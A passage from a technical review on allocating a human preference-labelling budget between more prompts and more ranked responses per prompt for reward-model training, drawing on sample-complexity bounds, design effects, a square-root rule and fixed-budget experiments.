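The number of sets the annotator must judge doesn't depend on the set size k, so asking for the favourite of ten items is no better, in order of magnitude, than asking for the favourite of two. If the annotator instead ranks the top m items in each set, the number of sets required falls by a factor of about m. The researchers give algorithms that achieve both rates up to logarithmic factors.

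*Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (Saha and Gopalan, 2018) shows similar results when the goal is to order the whole pool. The algorithm may misorder two items only if their scores are within ε of each other. With winner feedback, it needs on the order of (N/ε²) ln(N/δ) rounds, again regardless of k. Feedback that ranks the top m items in each round divides that number by m.

One of their algorithms shows why most of the gain from larger sets is lost. It picks a reference item, called the pivot, splits the other items into groups of k-1, and adds the pivot to every group. A round helps to compare an item with the pivot only if one of those two wins. This happens less often in a larger group, so the algorithm shows each group a number of times proportional to k. Going from two items per set to ten divides the number of groups by nine but multiplies the rounds per group by five.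 The total number of rounds therefore falls by a factor of 1.8, which equals 2(1 - 1/K) for ten options. The theorem gives only an order of magnitude, which ignores constant factors like this one, so it is compatible with a saving of up to half.

The top-m result also agrees with the Fisher calculation. Naming the top three of nine options in order is worth 5.24 effective comparisons, 2.9 times as many as naming only the winner.

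These theorems rest on assumptions that matter for preference learning. They assume that the algorithm chooses each set after seeing earlier answers, that people choose according to the Plackett-Luce model, and that every item has its own score, so learning about one reveals nothing about another. They also count the budget in rounds, however many items each round shows. If the budget counted items shown instead, full rankings of k items would no longer have an advantage that grows with k, because each round would use k units of the budget. Only the constant-factor gain in the first row of the budget table would remain.

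Another difference is that any two items in the pool can appear together, whereas annotators usually compare only responses to the same prompt. Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, studied how to assign items to people for ranking and found that the achievable accuracy depends on how well the comparisons connect the items. Random assignment connects them well enough to be optimal up to a logarithmic factor. When annotators never compare responses to different prompts, a reward model can link those responses only because it uses the same features to score them all.

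Negahban and colleagues' model is closer to this situation because it lets people and items share hidden features. In it, two people who agree about some items probably agree about others, so one person's rankings help predict another's. They found that when each person ranks k items instead of making a single comparison, the number of responses needed falls by a factor of k. Here too, the saving is in the number of rankings, not the number of items read.

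### Learning a reward shared across prompts

Zhu and colleagues analysed a setting closer to an actual reward model. Each of n prompts comes with K responses and a full ranking that follows the Plackett-Luce model. The reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as the outputs of a language model's second-to-last layer, and training estimates the weights. The researchers measured the typical error in the predicted reward differences between responses in the data. For training on the full Plackett-Luce likelihood, and leaving out a small regularisation term, they proved that with probability at least 1 - δ

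$$\text{error} \le C\sqrt{\frac{K^4\,(d + \log(1/\delta))}{\gamma^2 n}}$$

where C is a constant and γ depends on how large the rewards can be.

The formula is an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't show whether a larger K would make the error smaller or larger. The limit quadruples when K goes from two to four, but Zhu and colleagues say this dependence on K is probably loose, an artefact of the proof, and they restrict their attention to small, fixed K. The theorem does show that for any given K, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of prompts.

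Their bound for splitting each ranking into pairs does not depend on K, so it shows neither harm nor benefit from longer rankings. The researchers also proved that, as the number of prompts grows, training on the full likelihood is at least as precise as training on the split pairs. For nearly equal rewards, the difference is fairly small. Splitting reduces a ranking of four from 3.83 effective comparisons to 3.6, and a ranking of nine from 12.3 to 10.8. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, and most of the gap between 36 and 12.3 comes from shared errors in the ranking, not from how the reward model uses it.

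More precise weights also don't guarantee a better language model. Zhu and colleagues constructed an example with four possible responses in which choosing the response with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons are available. The data barely covers one part of the feature space, so the estimate there stays unreliable. Lowering the estimated reward of poorly covered responses avoids the failure. Counting effective comparisons won't reveal the problem, because the count can be large even when almost all the comparisons involve responses the final model will rarely give.

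### A bound that improves with more options

Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, aimed to prove that longer rankings help. They noted that the guarantees in three earlier analyses, including Zhu and colleagues', got worse as K grew, even though a longer ranking contains more information. In their setting, a random prompt arrives in each of T rounds, and an algorithm chooses up to K responses from a larger pool and receives a Plackett-Luce ranking of them. The reward is again a weighted sum of d features. After the last round, the algorithm must choose a response to each prompt, and the researchers measure how far its expected reward falls short of the best possible.

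Their algorithm, M-AUPO, starts with the pair whose ranking should reduce its uncertainty most. It then adds responses one at a time, as long as the average uncertainty of the set doesn't fall. If every set reaches K responses and T is large, the main part of the bound on the shortfall is

$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{KT}}\right)$$

where the notation hides constants and logarithms. Going from two options to four lowers this bound by 29% for the same number of rounds. The researchers also proved that no algorithm can guarantee a shortfall below the order of d/(K√T). The two limits differ by a factor of √K, so the true benefit of additional options could be larger than the guarantee.

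Each round here is one ranking task. If the budget counts labelled responses instead, K times T is fixed, and the main part of the upper bound is the same for every K. The paper doesn't make this conversion, but it follows from the formula. The result also agrees with the Fisher calculation, where the gain per labelled response is at most a factor of four, a constant that this notation omits. The lower bound would still allow an improvement with K, so at a fixed number of responses the theorem neither proves an improvement nor rules one out.

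The requirement that T be large is demanding, because the full bound has a second term that shrinks faster with T but starts from a high value. For training on the full likelihood, that term grows with K⁴. Splitting rankings into pairs removes the K⁴, provided K is small relative to the number of features, and also requires less computation. Even with splitting, for five features, two options and the smallest range of rewards the theorem covers, the main term exceeds the second only after about eight million rounds, ignoring hidden constants and logarithms. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the bound for datasets of realistic size.

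One simulation used five features, 100 prompts and 100 possible responses. Over 200 rounds, the shortfall decreased as the maximum set size rose from two to ten, with both training methods. Further experiments used 5,000 prompts from each of two real datasets, a search collection with 100 candidate answers per question and Nectar, which has seven. A language model with two billion parameters supplied the features. A gold reward model, which stood in for human annotators, generated the rankings and measured the shortfall. Over 20,000 rounds on both datasets, larger sets again led to a smaller shortfall, with the maximum set size going up to seven.

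The gold model produced rankings from the Plackett-Luce formula, so the simulation left out the fatigue that longer lists might cause in human annotators. All the comparisons also fixed the number of rounds. Over 20,000 rounds, an annotator would read 40,000 responses with pairs and up to 140,000 with sets of seven. The experiments therefore show that a ranking task is more informative when the set is larger, but they don't test whether the reward model would have learned less from the same 140,000 responses split into 70,000 pairs.

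## Why new prompts matter and how to calculate the number of options

Counts of effective comparisons usually overstate the value of repeated judgements on one prompt, because anything peculiar to that prompt affects all of them. For example, if the prompt involves a twelve-year-old who needs worked examples, that need affects every judgement.

### What judgements on one prompt share

Medical researchers have the same problem when they assign whole groups, such as the patients of one general practice, to a treatment. Members of a group tend to give similar results because they share characteristics and outside influences (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015, *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*). Similarly, judgements on one prompt share its topic and difficulty, and often an annotator.

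Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. For m judgements per prompt, it is

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where ρ is the correlation between two judgements on the same prompt. Dividing the number of judgements by the design effect gives the number of independent judgements that would carry the same information. If ρ is 0, judgements on the same prompt are as good as judgements on separate prompts. If ρ is 1, they are all identical and one would have been enough.

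With six judgements on a prompt and a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between them, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5, so the six count as about 1.7 independent judgements. More judgements on the same prompt would add little, because the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ = 2.

This loss adds to the effect of shared errors within a ranking, which already reduce the six pairs derived from four options to 3.83 effective comparisons. At a correlation of 0.5, these are equivalent to 1.6 comparisons on separate prompts. A ranking of nine options gives 12.3 effective comparisons, which are equivalent to 1.9 on separate prompts at the same correlation.

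Judgements by the same annotator can be correlated even when each is on a new prompt. If one person judges 100 prompts and any two of those judgements have a correlation of only 0.05, the design effect is 5.95 and the 100 judgements count as about 17 independent ones. A buyer therefore also has to spread prompts over several annotators. Rutterford and colleagues warn that calculating with the average group size underestimates the sample needed when groups vary in size, which would apply to InstructGPT's mixture of rankings of four to nine responses.

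### The error for a given budget

Suppose a buyer wants to estimate how much annotators value a worked example, averaged over all the prompts users might send. The between-prompt variance σ_b² measures how much that value differs across prompts. The within-prompt variance σ_w² measures the noise in an estimate from one effective comparison.

With m_K effective comparisons on a prompt, the noise falls to σ_w²/m_K. The between-prompt variance stays the same, since all the judgements concern the same prompt. An estimate from one prompt therefore has variance σ_b² + σ_w²/m_K, and averaging over n independent prompts divides this by n. If each prompt costs a and each option costs b, a budget of B covers B/(a + bK) prompts, so the variance of the final estimate is

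$$V(K) = \left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{m_K}\right)\frac{a + bK}{B}$$

Adding options reduces the noise on each prompt but raises the cost per prompt, so the budget covers fewer prompts. The correlation in the design effect is the between-prompt share of the total variance, σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²). A correlation of 0.5 means the between-prompt and within-prompt variances are equal.

If each prompt takes one minute and each response takes 30 seconds, annotators can compare pairs of responses on 6,000 prompts in 12,000 minutes, or fully rank nine responses on about 2,180. The rankings provide about 26,900 effective comparisons, 4.5 times as many as the pairs. But if the between-prompt and within-prompt variances are equal, the error variance from the rankings is 49% higher because they cover fewer prompts. If the within-prompt variance is nine times the between-prompt variance, the error variance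 from the rankings is 52% lower.

### The square-root rule

The best K has a simple formula when every option adds one effective comparison, so that m_K = K. Multiplying out V(K) gives

$$B\,V(K) = a\sigma_b^2 + b\sigma_w^2 + b\sigma_b^2 K + \frac{a\sigma_w^2}{K}$$

Only the last two terms depend on K. The term bσ_b²K grows steadily, while aσ_w²/K falls quickly at first and then more slowly. V(K) is smallest where an extra option raises the growing term by as much as it lowers the falling one, which happens when bσ_b² = aσ_w²/K². Solving for K gives

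$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{a}{b} \times \frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}$$

The assumption that m_K = K suits tasks in which the annotator grades each response separately. It is also nearly right for a full ranking of four, but it is too high for a pair and too low for a ranking of nine. The table compares the rule with the best whole number of options, using the m_K values from the previous section. The cost ratios of 0.13 and 9.6 come from the average text lengths in Meta's chat data and OpenAI's summarisation data, and the ratio of 2 comes from the one-minute prompt with 30-second responses. The variance ratios are illustrative, and a buyer would need a pilot to measure them.

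| Prompt cost / option cost | Within / between variance | Square-root rule | Best K, full ranking | Best K, winner only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (chat) | 1 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.13 (chat) | 4 | 0.7 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.13 (chat) | 9 | 1.1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.8 | 5 | 2 or 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 4.2 | 6 | 3 |
| 9.6 (summaries) | 1 | 3.1 | 4 | 3 |
| 9.6 (summaries) | 4 | 6.2 | 7 | 4 |
| 9.6 (summaries) | 9 | 9.3 | 10 | 4 |

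A comparison needs at least two responses, so any result below 2 means two options. The rule gives lower numbers than the full-ranking column because it counts a pair as two effective comparisons when it provides only one. In chat with a variance ratio of 4, ranking four responses would give an error variance 21% lower than comparing pairs, even though the prompt takes little time to read. This assumes that annotators work as quickly and carefully per reply when ranking four long replies as when comparing two. If they only pick the best response, the ideal number of options is at most four in all of these cases.

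Long or difficult prompts raise the best K, because each new prompt uses more of the budget. Noisy judgements also raise it, since repetition averages out noise. Long responses lower it, and a wide range of uses does too, as with a general chatbot that handles poetry, tax and medical questions. The prompt cost should include finding, writing and checking the prompt as well as reading it. If a buyer can obtain only 2,000 suitable prompts, the rule no longer applies once all of them are used, and any remaining money has to go on more options or repeated judgements.

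A rough estimate of the variances is often enough, because the error changes slowly near the best K. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency*, a paper on medical studies, gives an example in which each subject costs 60 units and each measurement costs 10. The square-root rule gives 3.74 measurements per subject. A study with four would cost 8,400, compared with 8,640 for three, 8,580 for five and 12,180 for one. Since K* depends on the square root of the variance ratio, an estimate of that ratio that is four times too high only doubles K*. When m_K = K, the formula for V(K) implies that using half or twice the best number raises the error variance by at most 12.5%.

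### Bounds for responses sampled from a model

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, studied a similar choice at a later stage of training, when developers already have a reward model. The language model generates K responses to each of n prompts, and the reward model scores them. The researchers wanted to know how far the average score, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, could be from the average over all prompts and responses. With probability at least 1 - δ, the sampling error is no more than

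$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}\right)(1 + 2\beta\tau)\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where β is the strength of the penalty and τ limits how much a single response can add to it. In the first bracket, the 1 comes from having a limited number of prompts and the 1/√K from having a limited number of responses to each, so extra responses reduce only the second term. Even perfect knowledge of the average score on each prompt would not make up for having too few prompts.

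If every response costs the same and prompts are free, the bound is lowest with one response per prompt. With a budget of 1,000 responses, for example, using 250 prompts with four responses each instead of 1,000 prompts with one makes the bound 50% larger.

Prompts aren't free in practice, because a language model has to process the prompt before it can generate a response. It can then reuse that computation for further responses. Tang and colleagues model this with a processing cost c_prefill per prompt and a generation cost c_decode per response. Leaving out constants, they minimise

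$$(c_{\text{prefill}} + K c_{\text{decode}})\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}\right)^2$$

and find that the best K is (c_prefill/c_decode)^{2/3}, or one if that is larger. When processing a prompt costs eight times as much as generating a response, the rule gives four responses per prompt. When it costs 27 times as much, it gives nine.

They also derive a version that uses the actual variances, which gives the same square-root rule as above. With a cost ratio of 8 and equal variances, it recommends 2.8 responses per prompt, while the two-thirds rule recommends four. The two-thirds rule recommends more because it comes from a worst-case bound, which uses only the range of possible scores and adds the prompt error and the response error in full. Independent errors partly cancel, so their variances add, not the errors themselves. The bound therefore makes the response error look larger relative to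 the prompt error, so reducing it looks more worthwhile.

These rules apply to responses sampled from the trained model and scored automatically, so they don't determine how to divide human labels. Tang and colleagues state that their analysis gives no explicit rule for the number of preference labels. Using one response per prompt is also impossible when an annotator has to compare responses.

*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about single responses for another task, estimating how different two language models are. The variance of the estimate is the between-prompt variance divided by the number of prompts, plus the within-prompt variance divided by the total number of responses. With the total number of responses fixed, one response per prompt is best, provided that independent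 prompts are available at no extra cost. But one of the paper's alternative measures first subtracts each prompt's average, so it needs at least two responses per prompt. Preference data needs two for a similar reason, since only a comparison cancels the prompt's unknown reward level.

### Distinct items and comparisons are separate requirements

*On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* (Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that has N items, each described by d features, and receives M noisy comparisons between random pairs. The items could be patient records that a doctor compares by severity. The goal is to learn how much each feature matters, up to an overall scale.

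The theorem guarantees an error below ε with high probability if N/log²N is at least of order d/(ε²λ) and M is at least of order dN log³N/(ε²λ), where λ is the variance of the features along the direction in which the items differ least. Both conditions must hold, so under this guarantee extra comparisons can't make up for too few items. Ignoring logarithms, halving the error takes four times as many distinct items.

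The researchers tested this with simulated data. They fixed the number of items (N) at 2,500 and increased the number of comparisons from 300 to 50,000. The error fell at first, but the improvement became insignificant after about N log N comparisons, roughly 19,600. The same thing happened when 20% or 40% of the answers were wrong. When they increased the number of items and comparisons together, the error kept falling.

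When the improvement stopped, each item had appeared in about 16 comparisons. A response in a ranking of four appears in only three derived pairs, so typical preference data is far from this limit if responses count as the items. Any two items could also appear together, as in the fixed pools that Saha and Gopalan studied. Kadıoğlu and colleagues assume a linear model and Gaussian features, and they say their requirement for M could probably be lower.

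Part of the limit also comes from their method, which averages the feature differences in the comparisons and relies on the items being a random Gaussian sample. Reward models normally use maximum likelihood instead. If the linear model were exactly right and the choices were noisy, the maximum likelihood estimate would keep improving with repeated comparisons of the same items, as long as those items varied in every feature. Preference learning still needs new prompts because no simple model is exactly right for every prompt.

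### From an average to a reward model

The formula for V(K) is exact for an average over independent, randomly chosen prompts, provided that m_K is right and the noise and cost per option don't change with K. A reward model has the harder task of predicting which response is better on each prompt, so the formula is only a guide to how the model will perform.

For a reward model, the between-prompt variance σ_b² should include only differences between prompts in what makes one answer better than another. If answers to easy prompts are generally good and answers to hard prompts generally poor, individual grades will also vary a great deal from prompt to prompt, but comparing answers to the same prompt cancels this difference. A buyer who estimated σ_b² from raw grades would therefore overstate it and choose too few options per prompt.

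A reward model also reads the prompt, so it can learn that twelve-year-olds want examples and accountants want formulas. Some of the variation between prompts then becomes predictable. Rutterford and colleagues describe a similar effect in medical trials, where adjusting for patients' starting measurements reduces the correlation within groups. The drop in unexplained variance favours more options per prompt. But the model needs prompts of both kinds to learn this pattern, and it needs more prompts when there are more patterns to learn. V(K) does not show which of these effects is stronger.

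The purpose of the data also matters, as illustrated by two studies of human evaluation that varied the number of ratings per item instead of the number of options. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compared rating n documents once with rating n/2 documents twice. Single ratings consistently gave more stable rankings across repeated studies, which is consistent with the formula when items are cheap.

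*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found cases where the opposite split was necessary. With a budget of 1,000 ratings, detecting a difference with two of its measures took 100 ratings per item under one resampling method and 40 under another, leaving only 10 or 25 items. One of the measures, Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares whole distributions, which are hard to estimate from a handful of ratings per item. A reward model meant to predict how divided people are may therefore need many judgements on each prompt, while one that predicts the usual preference can learn from fewer.

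### When users send different prompts

The calculation so far assumes that the labelled prompts are a random sample of those the model will receive in use. Often they aren't, and this mismatch is called prompt shift. For example, annotators may write short, tidy questions while users paste in long documents, or a company may launch its chatbot in a new field.

Tang and colleagues bound its effect on the average reward. If L is the reward model's mean squared error on the kinds of prompts and responses in its training data, the error in use is no more than

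$$C_{\text{prompt}} \times C_{\text{pol}} \times \sqrt{L}$$

C_pol measures how far the trained model's responses differ from the labelled ones, and C_prompt measures how far the prompts in use differ from the labelled prompts. C_prompt is the root mean square, over the labelled data, of the ratio of each kind of prompt's share in use to its share in the labelled data.

Suppose 90% of the labelled prompts come from schoolchildren and 10% from accountants, but in use the two groups send equal numbers. Then

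$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \sqrt{0.9\left(\frac{0.5}{0.9}\right)^2 + 0.1\left(\frac{0.5}{0.1}\right)^2} \approx 1.67$$

If accountants wrote only 1% of the labelled prompts, the factor would be about 5, and if they wrote none, the bound would give no guarantee.

Suppose the buyer estimates the value of a worked example separately for the two groups, with the same variance per prompt, and gives each group half the weight in the average. Because so few of the prompts come from accountants, an average from 10,000 labelled prompts is then only as precise as one from 10,000/1.67², or about 3,600, prompts split evenly between the groups.

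Adding more options per prompt does not change C_prompt. Adding more prompts from the same source doesn't change it either, although it may reduce L. Only changing the mix of prompts lowers C_prompt, and an even split in this example would reduce it to 1. For a buyer who expects prompt shift, 500 new questions from accountants may be more useful than several thousand from schoolchildren.

The bound is more useful for understanding the problem than for predicting an error rate. L compares the learned reward with the true one, and Tang and colleagues note that L usually can't be measured from pairwise labels. L also counts errors in a prompt's overall reward level, even though these don't change the response that best-of-n sampling selects. Prompt shift could therefore do much less damage than the bound allows.

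Rare kinds of prompts may justify a different number of options. If a suitable question from an accountant costs four times as much to obtain and read as one from a schoolchild, and the other quantities are the same, the square-root rule gives the accountant's question twice as many options. A buyer can first choose a mix of prompts that matches the expected use, then set K separately for each kind.

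## Experiments that held the amount of annotation fixed

The best split depends on variances that a buyer rarely knows in advance. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model on each split and comparing the results. Song and colleagues did this with two to four options per prompt, and Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, used two to 128. Both studies fixed the number of labelled responses and used reward models in place of human annotators.

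### Splitting 48,000 labelled responses

Song and colleagues used Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data, which has two responses per prompt and a human annotator's choice of the better one. They generated two more responses per prompt using Curie, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, and Alpaca, an instruction-following version of Meta's LLaMA. The new responses had no human labels, so the researchers ranked all four by a reward model's scores, replacing the original human choice.

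One set of runs trained language models on 24,000 prompts with two options each, 16,000 with three, or 12,000 with four. A second set used an eighth as much data. The larger sets of prompts contained the smaller ones, and the longer rankings contained the shorter ones, which reduced chance variation between datasets.

The researchers used two training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the language model to reproduce only the top-ranked response. Preference ranking optimisation (PRO) trains it on the whole ranking, using a formula much like Plackett-Luce. A second, larger reward model scored the trained models' responses to test prompts.

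| Labelled responses | Model and method | Two options | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48,000 | OPT-1.3B, PRO | 53.78 | 54.67 | 55.30 |
| 48,000 | OPT-1.3B, supervised | 52.63 | 54.18 | 55.06 |
| 48,000 | LLaMA-7B, PRO | 55.16 | 55.89 | 57.50 |
| 48,000 | LLaMA-7B, supervised | 54.63 | 55.53 | 56.13 |
| 6,000 | OPT-1.3B, PRO | 50.13 | 50.76 | 52.28 |
| 6,000 | OPT-1.3B, supervised | 50.47 | 51.26 | 51.93 |
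| 6,000 | LLaMA-7B, PRO | 53.31 | 53.00 | 55.25 |
| 6,000 | LLaMA-7B, supervised | 53.80 | 53.74 | 55.05 |

Four options per prompt scored higher than two in every row. The score rose with each added option except in the two LLaMA rows with 6,000 labelled responses, where three options did slightly worse than two. Four options also beat two on each type of test prompt. For OPT trained with PRO on the larger budget, going from two options to four raised the score from 57.01 to 59.24 on harmlessness and from 50.06 to 51.35 on helpfulness.

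Song and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the LLaMA models' responses to randomly chosen test prompts, judging each pair in both orders for fairness. GPT-4 favoured the models trained with more options, as the reward scores did. The researchers suggest that a few prompts are enough to bring out what a language model can already do, while extra responses give it a clearer signal of what people prefer.

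### What else changed with the number of options

The three plans had the same number of labelled responses but different numbers of comparisons. Two options per prompt gave 24,000 derived pairs, three gave 48,000 and four gave 72,000. By the earlier calculation for noisy human rankings, four options would provide about 46,000 effective comparisons, compared with 24,000 from two.

The extra pairs can't explain the whole gain, because supervised fine-tuning also improved, and it trains on one response per prompt however many the reward model has ranked. For OPT on the larger budget, going from two options to four raised the supervised score by 2.43 points and the PRO score by only 1.52. Song and colleagues point out that a longer ranking is more likely to include a response people would prefer. The best of four responses is usually better to imitate than the best of two.

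This matters to anyone buying data for a reward model, which learns to score responses rather than imitate them and so wouldn't benefit directly from better text. Song and colleagues trained language models on the rankings and scored their responses. They did not test whether a reward model trained on 12,000 rankings of four responses would judge new responses more accurately than one trained on 24,000 pairs.

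Sets of two contained only the responses in Anthropic's data, while sets of four added responses from Curie and Alpaca. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more varied sources, and drawing all four responses from a single model might give a smaller gain. The experiment had no runs with four responses from one source, so it can't separate the effect of source variety from the effect of set size.

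The LLaMA results are also noisy, since the researchers trained each model with only one random seed. With PRO and four options, LLaMA scored 57.50 on 12,000 prompts, 56.42 on 16,000 and 57.26 on 24,000. The set of 16,000 included all of the first 12,000, so the fall of 1.08 points is more likely to be due to chance than to harm from the added prompts. That fall is larger than the 0.73 points LLaMA gained from a third option at a fixed budget, though well below the 2.34 points it gained from four options. The OPT results are more reliable because they come from three seeds.

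The GPT-4 check doesn't resolve this noise, because it also used LLaMA. The reward model that ranked the training data and the one that scored the results both came from the OpenAssistant project, so they may both give high scores to responses that people wouldn't prefer. The GPT-4 check does help with this second weakness.

### How much the extra prompts added

Song and colleagues also tested every combination of prompts and options, which separates the effect of adding prompts from that of adding options. Starting from 12,000 prompts with two options, OPT trained with PRO gained 1.00 point from doubling the prompts and 2.52 from doubling the options. Starting from 1,500 prompts, it gained 2.49 from doubling the prompts and 4.64 from doubling the options. Doubling the options added more in both cases, but doubling the prompts added more than twice as much from 1,500 as from 12,000.

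The number of prompts is a crude measure of their diversity, since many are near-repeats. Song and colleagues therefore measured diversity by multiplying the square root of the number of prompts by the share of neighbouring token pairs that were distinct. For rankings of a given length, scores rose roughly linearly with this measure. Doubling the number of prompts raises it by 41% if the share of distinct pairs stays the same, and by less if the new prompts repeat old wording.

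Song and colleagues then started from 6,000 prompts, added 6,000 more that had little wording in common with those already chosen, and compared the result with 12,000 random prompts. With PRO, OPT's scores rose by between 0.07 and 0.64 points. With supervised fine-tuning, they fell by 0.44 with two options and rose by 0.87 with three and 0.14 with four. Song and colleagues attributed the exceptions to normal fluctuation. All of these changes are small compared with the effect of adding two more options.

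### Keeping the best and worst of several responses

Jinnai and Honda reduced the number of prompts far enough to find a point where there were too few. They did this in a baseline for their method of selecting responses before labelling. Mistral-7B generated several responses to each prompt, a reward model labelled them all, and the researchers kept the best and worst as one training pair for DPO. Each time they doubled the number of responses per prompt, they halved the number of prompts.

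The scores below are averages over three runs on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. They come from Eurus, a separate reward model. The original Mistral model scored 878.

| Options per prompt | Share of prompts used | Score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | all | 1,059 | 11 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1,076 | 14 |
| 8 | 1/4 | 1,047 | 10 |
| 128 | 1/64 | 912 | 1 |

Jinnai and Honda describe their result for four options as consistent with that of Song and colleagues. But the 17-point gap between two options and four is about 1.7 standard errors, which is weak evidence with three runs on each side. The drop at 128 options is far too large to be due to chance.

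A small change in how the responses were sampled affected the score as much as the split did. Mistral sampled each token from the most likely candidates, whose probabilities added up to a chosen value p. The scores above used p = 0.9. With p = 0.8, which makes the text more predictable, two options per prompt scored 1,089, higher than four at p = 0.9. The standard deviation was 18, so this difference could also be due to chance.

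Jinnai and Honda repeated the AlpacaFarm comparison once under each of several other training settings. They changed the size of the adapter (the small set of added weights they trained), replaced DPO's loss function with one of two alternatives, and used Mistral's responses to train a smaller model, Dolly.

| Training setup | Two options, p = 0.8 | Two options, p = 0.9 | Two options, p = 1.0 | Four options | Eight options |
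|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, three runs | 1,089 | 1,059 | 1,044 | 1,076 | 1,047 |
| Smaller adapter | 997 | 971 | 1,010 | 1,032 | 994 |
| Larger adapter | 1,150 | 1,140 | 1,096 | 1,160 | 1,183 |
| Smaller adapter, hinge loss | 998 | 989 | 998 | 1,010 | 990 |
| Smaller adapter, KTO loss | 1,023 | 988 | 1,000 | 995 | 1,003 |
| Dolly | -1,207 | -1,214 | -1,233 | -1,221 | -1,233 |

Four options beat two at the same sampling setting in five of the six rows, but they beat the best two-option result in only three. The rows also reuse the same responses, so they aren't six independent tests. On this evidence, four options on half the prompts do about as well as two options on all of them.

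On Anthropic's data, eight options per prompt on a quarter of the prompts gave the best helpfulness score but by far the worst harmlessness score. For helpfulness, two options scored 1,571, four scored 1,567 and eight scored 1,609, with standard deviations of 15, 11 and 4. For harmlessness, the scores were 434, 447 and 313, with standard deviations of 5, 5 and 10.

Jinnai and Honda hypothesize that a model may learn to be helpful from a small set of very good responses, because the aim is to get as much of a quality as possible. They suggest that avoiding harm may require a wide range of examples, even mediocre ones, because there are many different things to avoid. This is plausible, but the helpfulness advantage is uncertain. Under a second scoring model, PairRM, the win rate over the original Mistral was 60.7% with two options and 60.5% with eight. Song and colleagues' results don't show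 the same pattern either. On their larger budget, having four options improved OPT's harmlessness more than its helpfulness.

Training on fewer AlpacaFarm prompts didn't consistently hurt performance on unfamiliar tasks, as measured by four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Going from two options per prompt to eight raised the score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, from 46.4% to 49.4%. It lowered the score on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, from 78.1% to 74.9%. Both changes were less than two standard errors, and the other two scores changed little.

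Two features of the design probably made large sets of responses look worse. The researchers trained on only one pair from each prompt, so a ranking of eight responses supplied just one of the 28 pairs it contained. They also made three passes over each dataset, so halving the number of prompts halved the number of training updates. With 128 responses per prompt, the model received 1/64 as many updates as with two. Song and colleagues instead trained every model for 4,000 steps, regardless of dataset size.

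Other assumptions favoured large sets. Jinnai and Honda assumed that labelling cost rises in proportion to the number of responses, although they acknowledge that people find longer lists increasingly hard to rank. The reward model also labelled the 128th response as reliably as the first.

### Evidence from document search

Developers of search systems face a similar choice between labelling more queries and labelling more documents per query. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this choice on MS MARCO, a collection of real search queries. The researchers trained a retriever, which turns queries and passages into vectors and returns the passages closest to each query. A language model had already marked several relevant passages for most queries, and the researchers fixed the total number of these positive labels.

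| Relevant passages per query | Share of queries used | Top-ten ranking score | Relevant passages found in the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | 29.83 | 93.60% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 29.50 | 93.80% |
| 3 | 1/3 | 27.81 | 93.65% |
| 4 | 1/4 | 26.57 | 93.67% |

The top-ten score is the mean reciprocal rank. A query scores 1 if its first relevant passage is ranked first, 1/2 if it is ranked second, and so on, and 0 if no relevant passage is in the top ten. Labelling more queries gave better results on this measure, though the difference between one label and two per query was small. The split made almost no difference to the share of relevant passages found in the top 1,000. Wang and colleagues advise labelling more queries when labels are expensive.

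Shorter training may explain some of the fall in ranking score. The researchers made three passes over the full set of queries and five over the quarter-size set, so the model with four labels per query received about 42% as many updates. The passages also came in order of usefulness, so each extra label per query was weaker than the one before. Unlike a model trained on comparisons, a retriever can learn from a single relevant passage per query, because passages for other queries serve as negative examples.

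Chen and Wu (2026), in *Test-Time Optimization of Query Embeddings with Ranking Aware Reward Maximization*, learned a small correction to the vectors of search queries, using relevance scores from another model. Their method is closer to preference learning because only differences between scores for the same query matter, so the system learns nothing from a query with one scored document. They fixed the total number of scored documents, expressed as an average over all 12,263 queries.

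When the budget allowed an average of two scored documents per query, scoring more documents on fewer queries worked better than scoring two on every query. With an average of ten, it was better to cover more queries. Chen and Wu conclude that the best balance depends on the size of the budget. They suggest that a query needs enough scored documents to give a reliable signal, and that after that new queries are more useful.

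If the best number of documents per query were the same at every budget, that would explain both results equally well. Suppose it were roughly ten. Concentrating the scores would then help at an average of two documents per query and hurt at an average of ten, where even the broadest plan scores ten per query because there are no more queries to cover. This would agree with the variance formula in the previous section, where a larger budget reduces the error of every split by the same factor and leaves the best K unchanged.

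However, this result doesn't justify asking people to rank ten documents per query. The scores came from a model that rated each document separately, so fatigue and comparisons between documents didn't affect them. The correction was also simple enough to learn from very few queries. When Chen and Wu shared one correction vector across all tasks, scores for 15 queries with ten documents each improved average search quality by 1.23 points on a 100-point scale. A reward model has much more to learn and probably needs far more prompts.

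### Tests on current models with human labels

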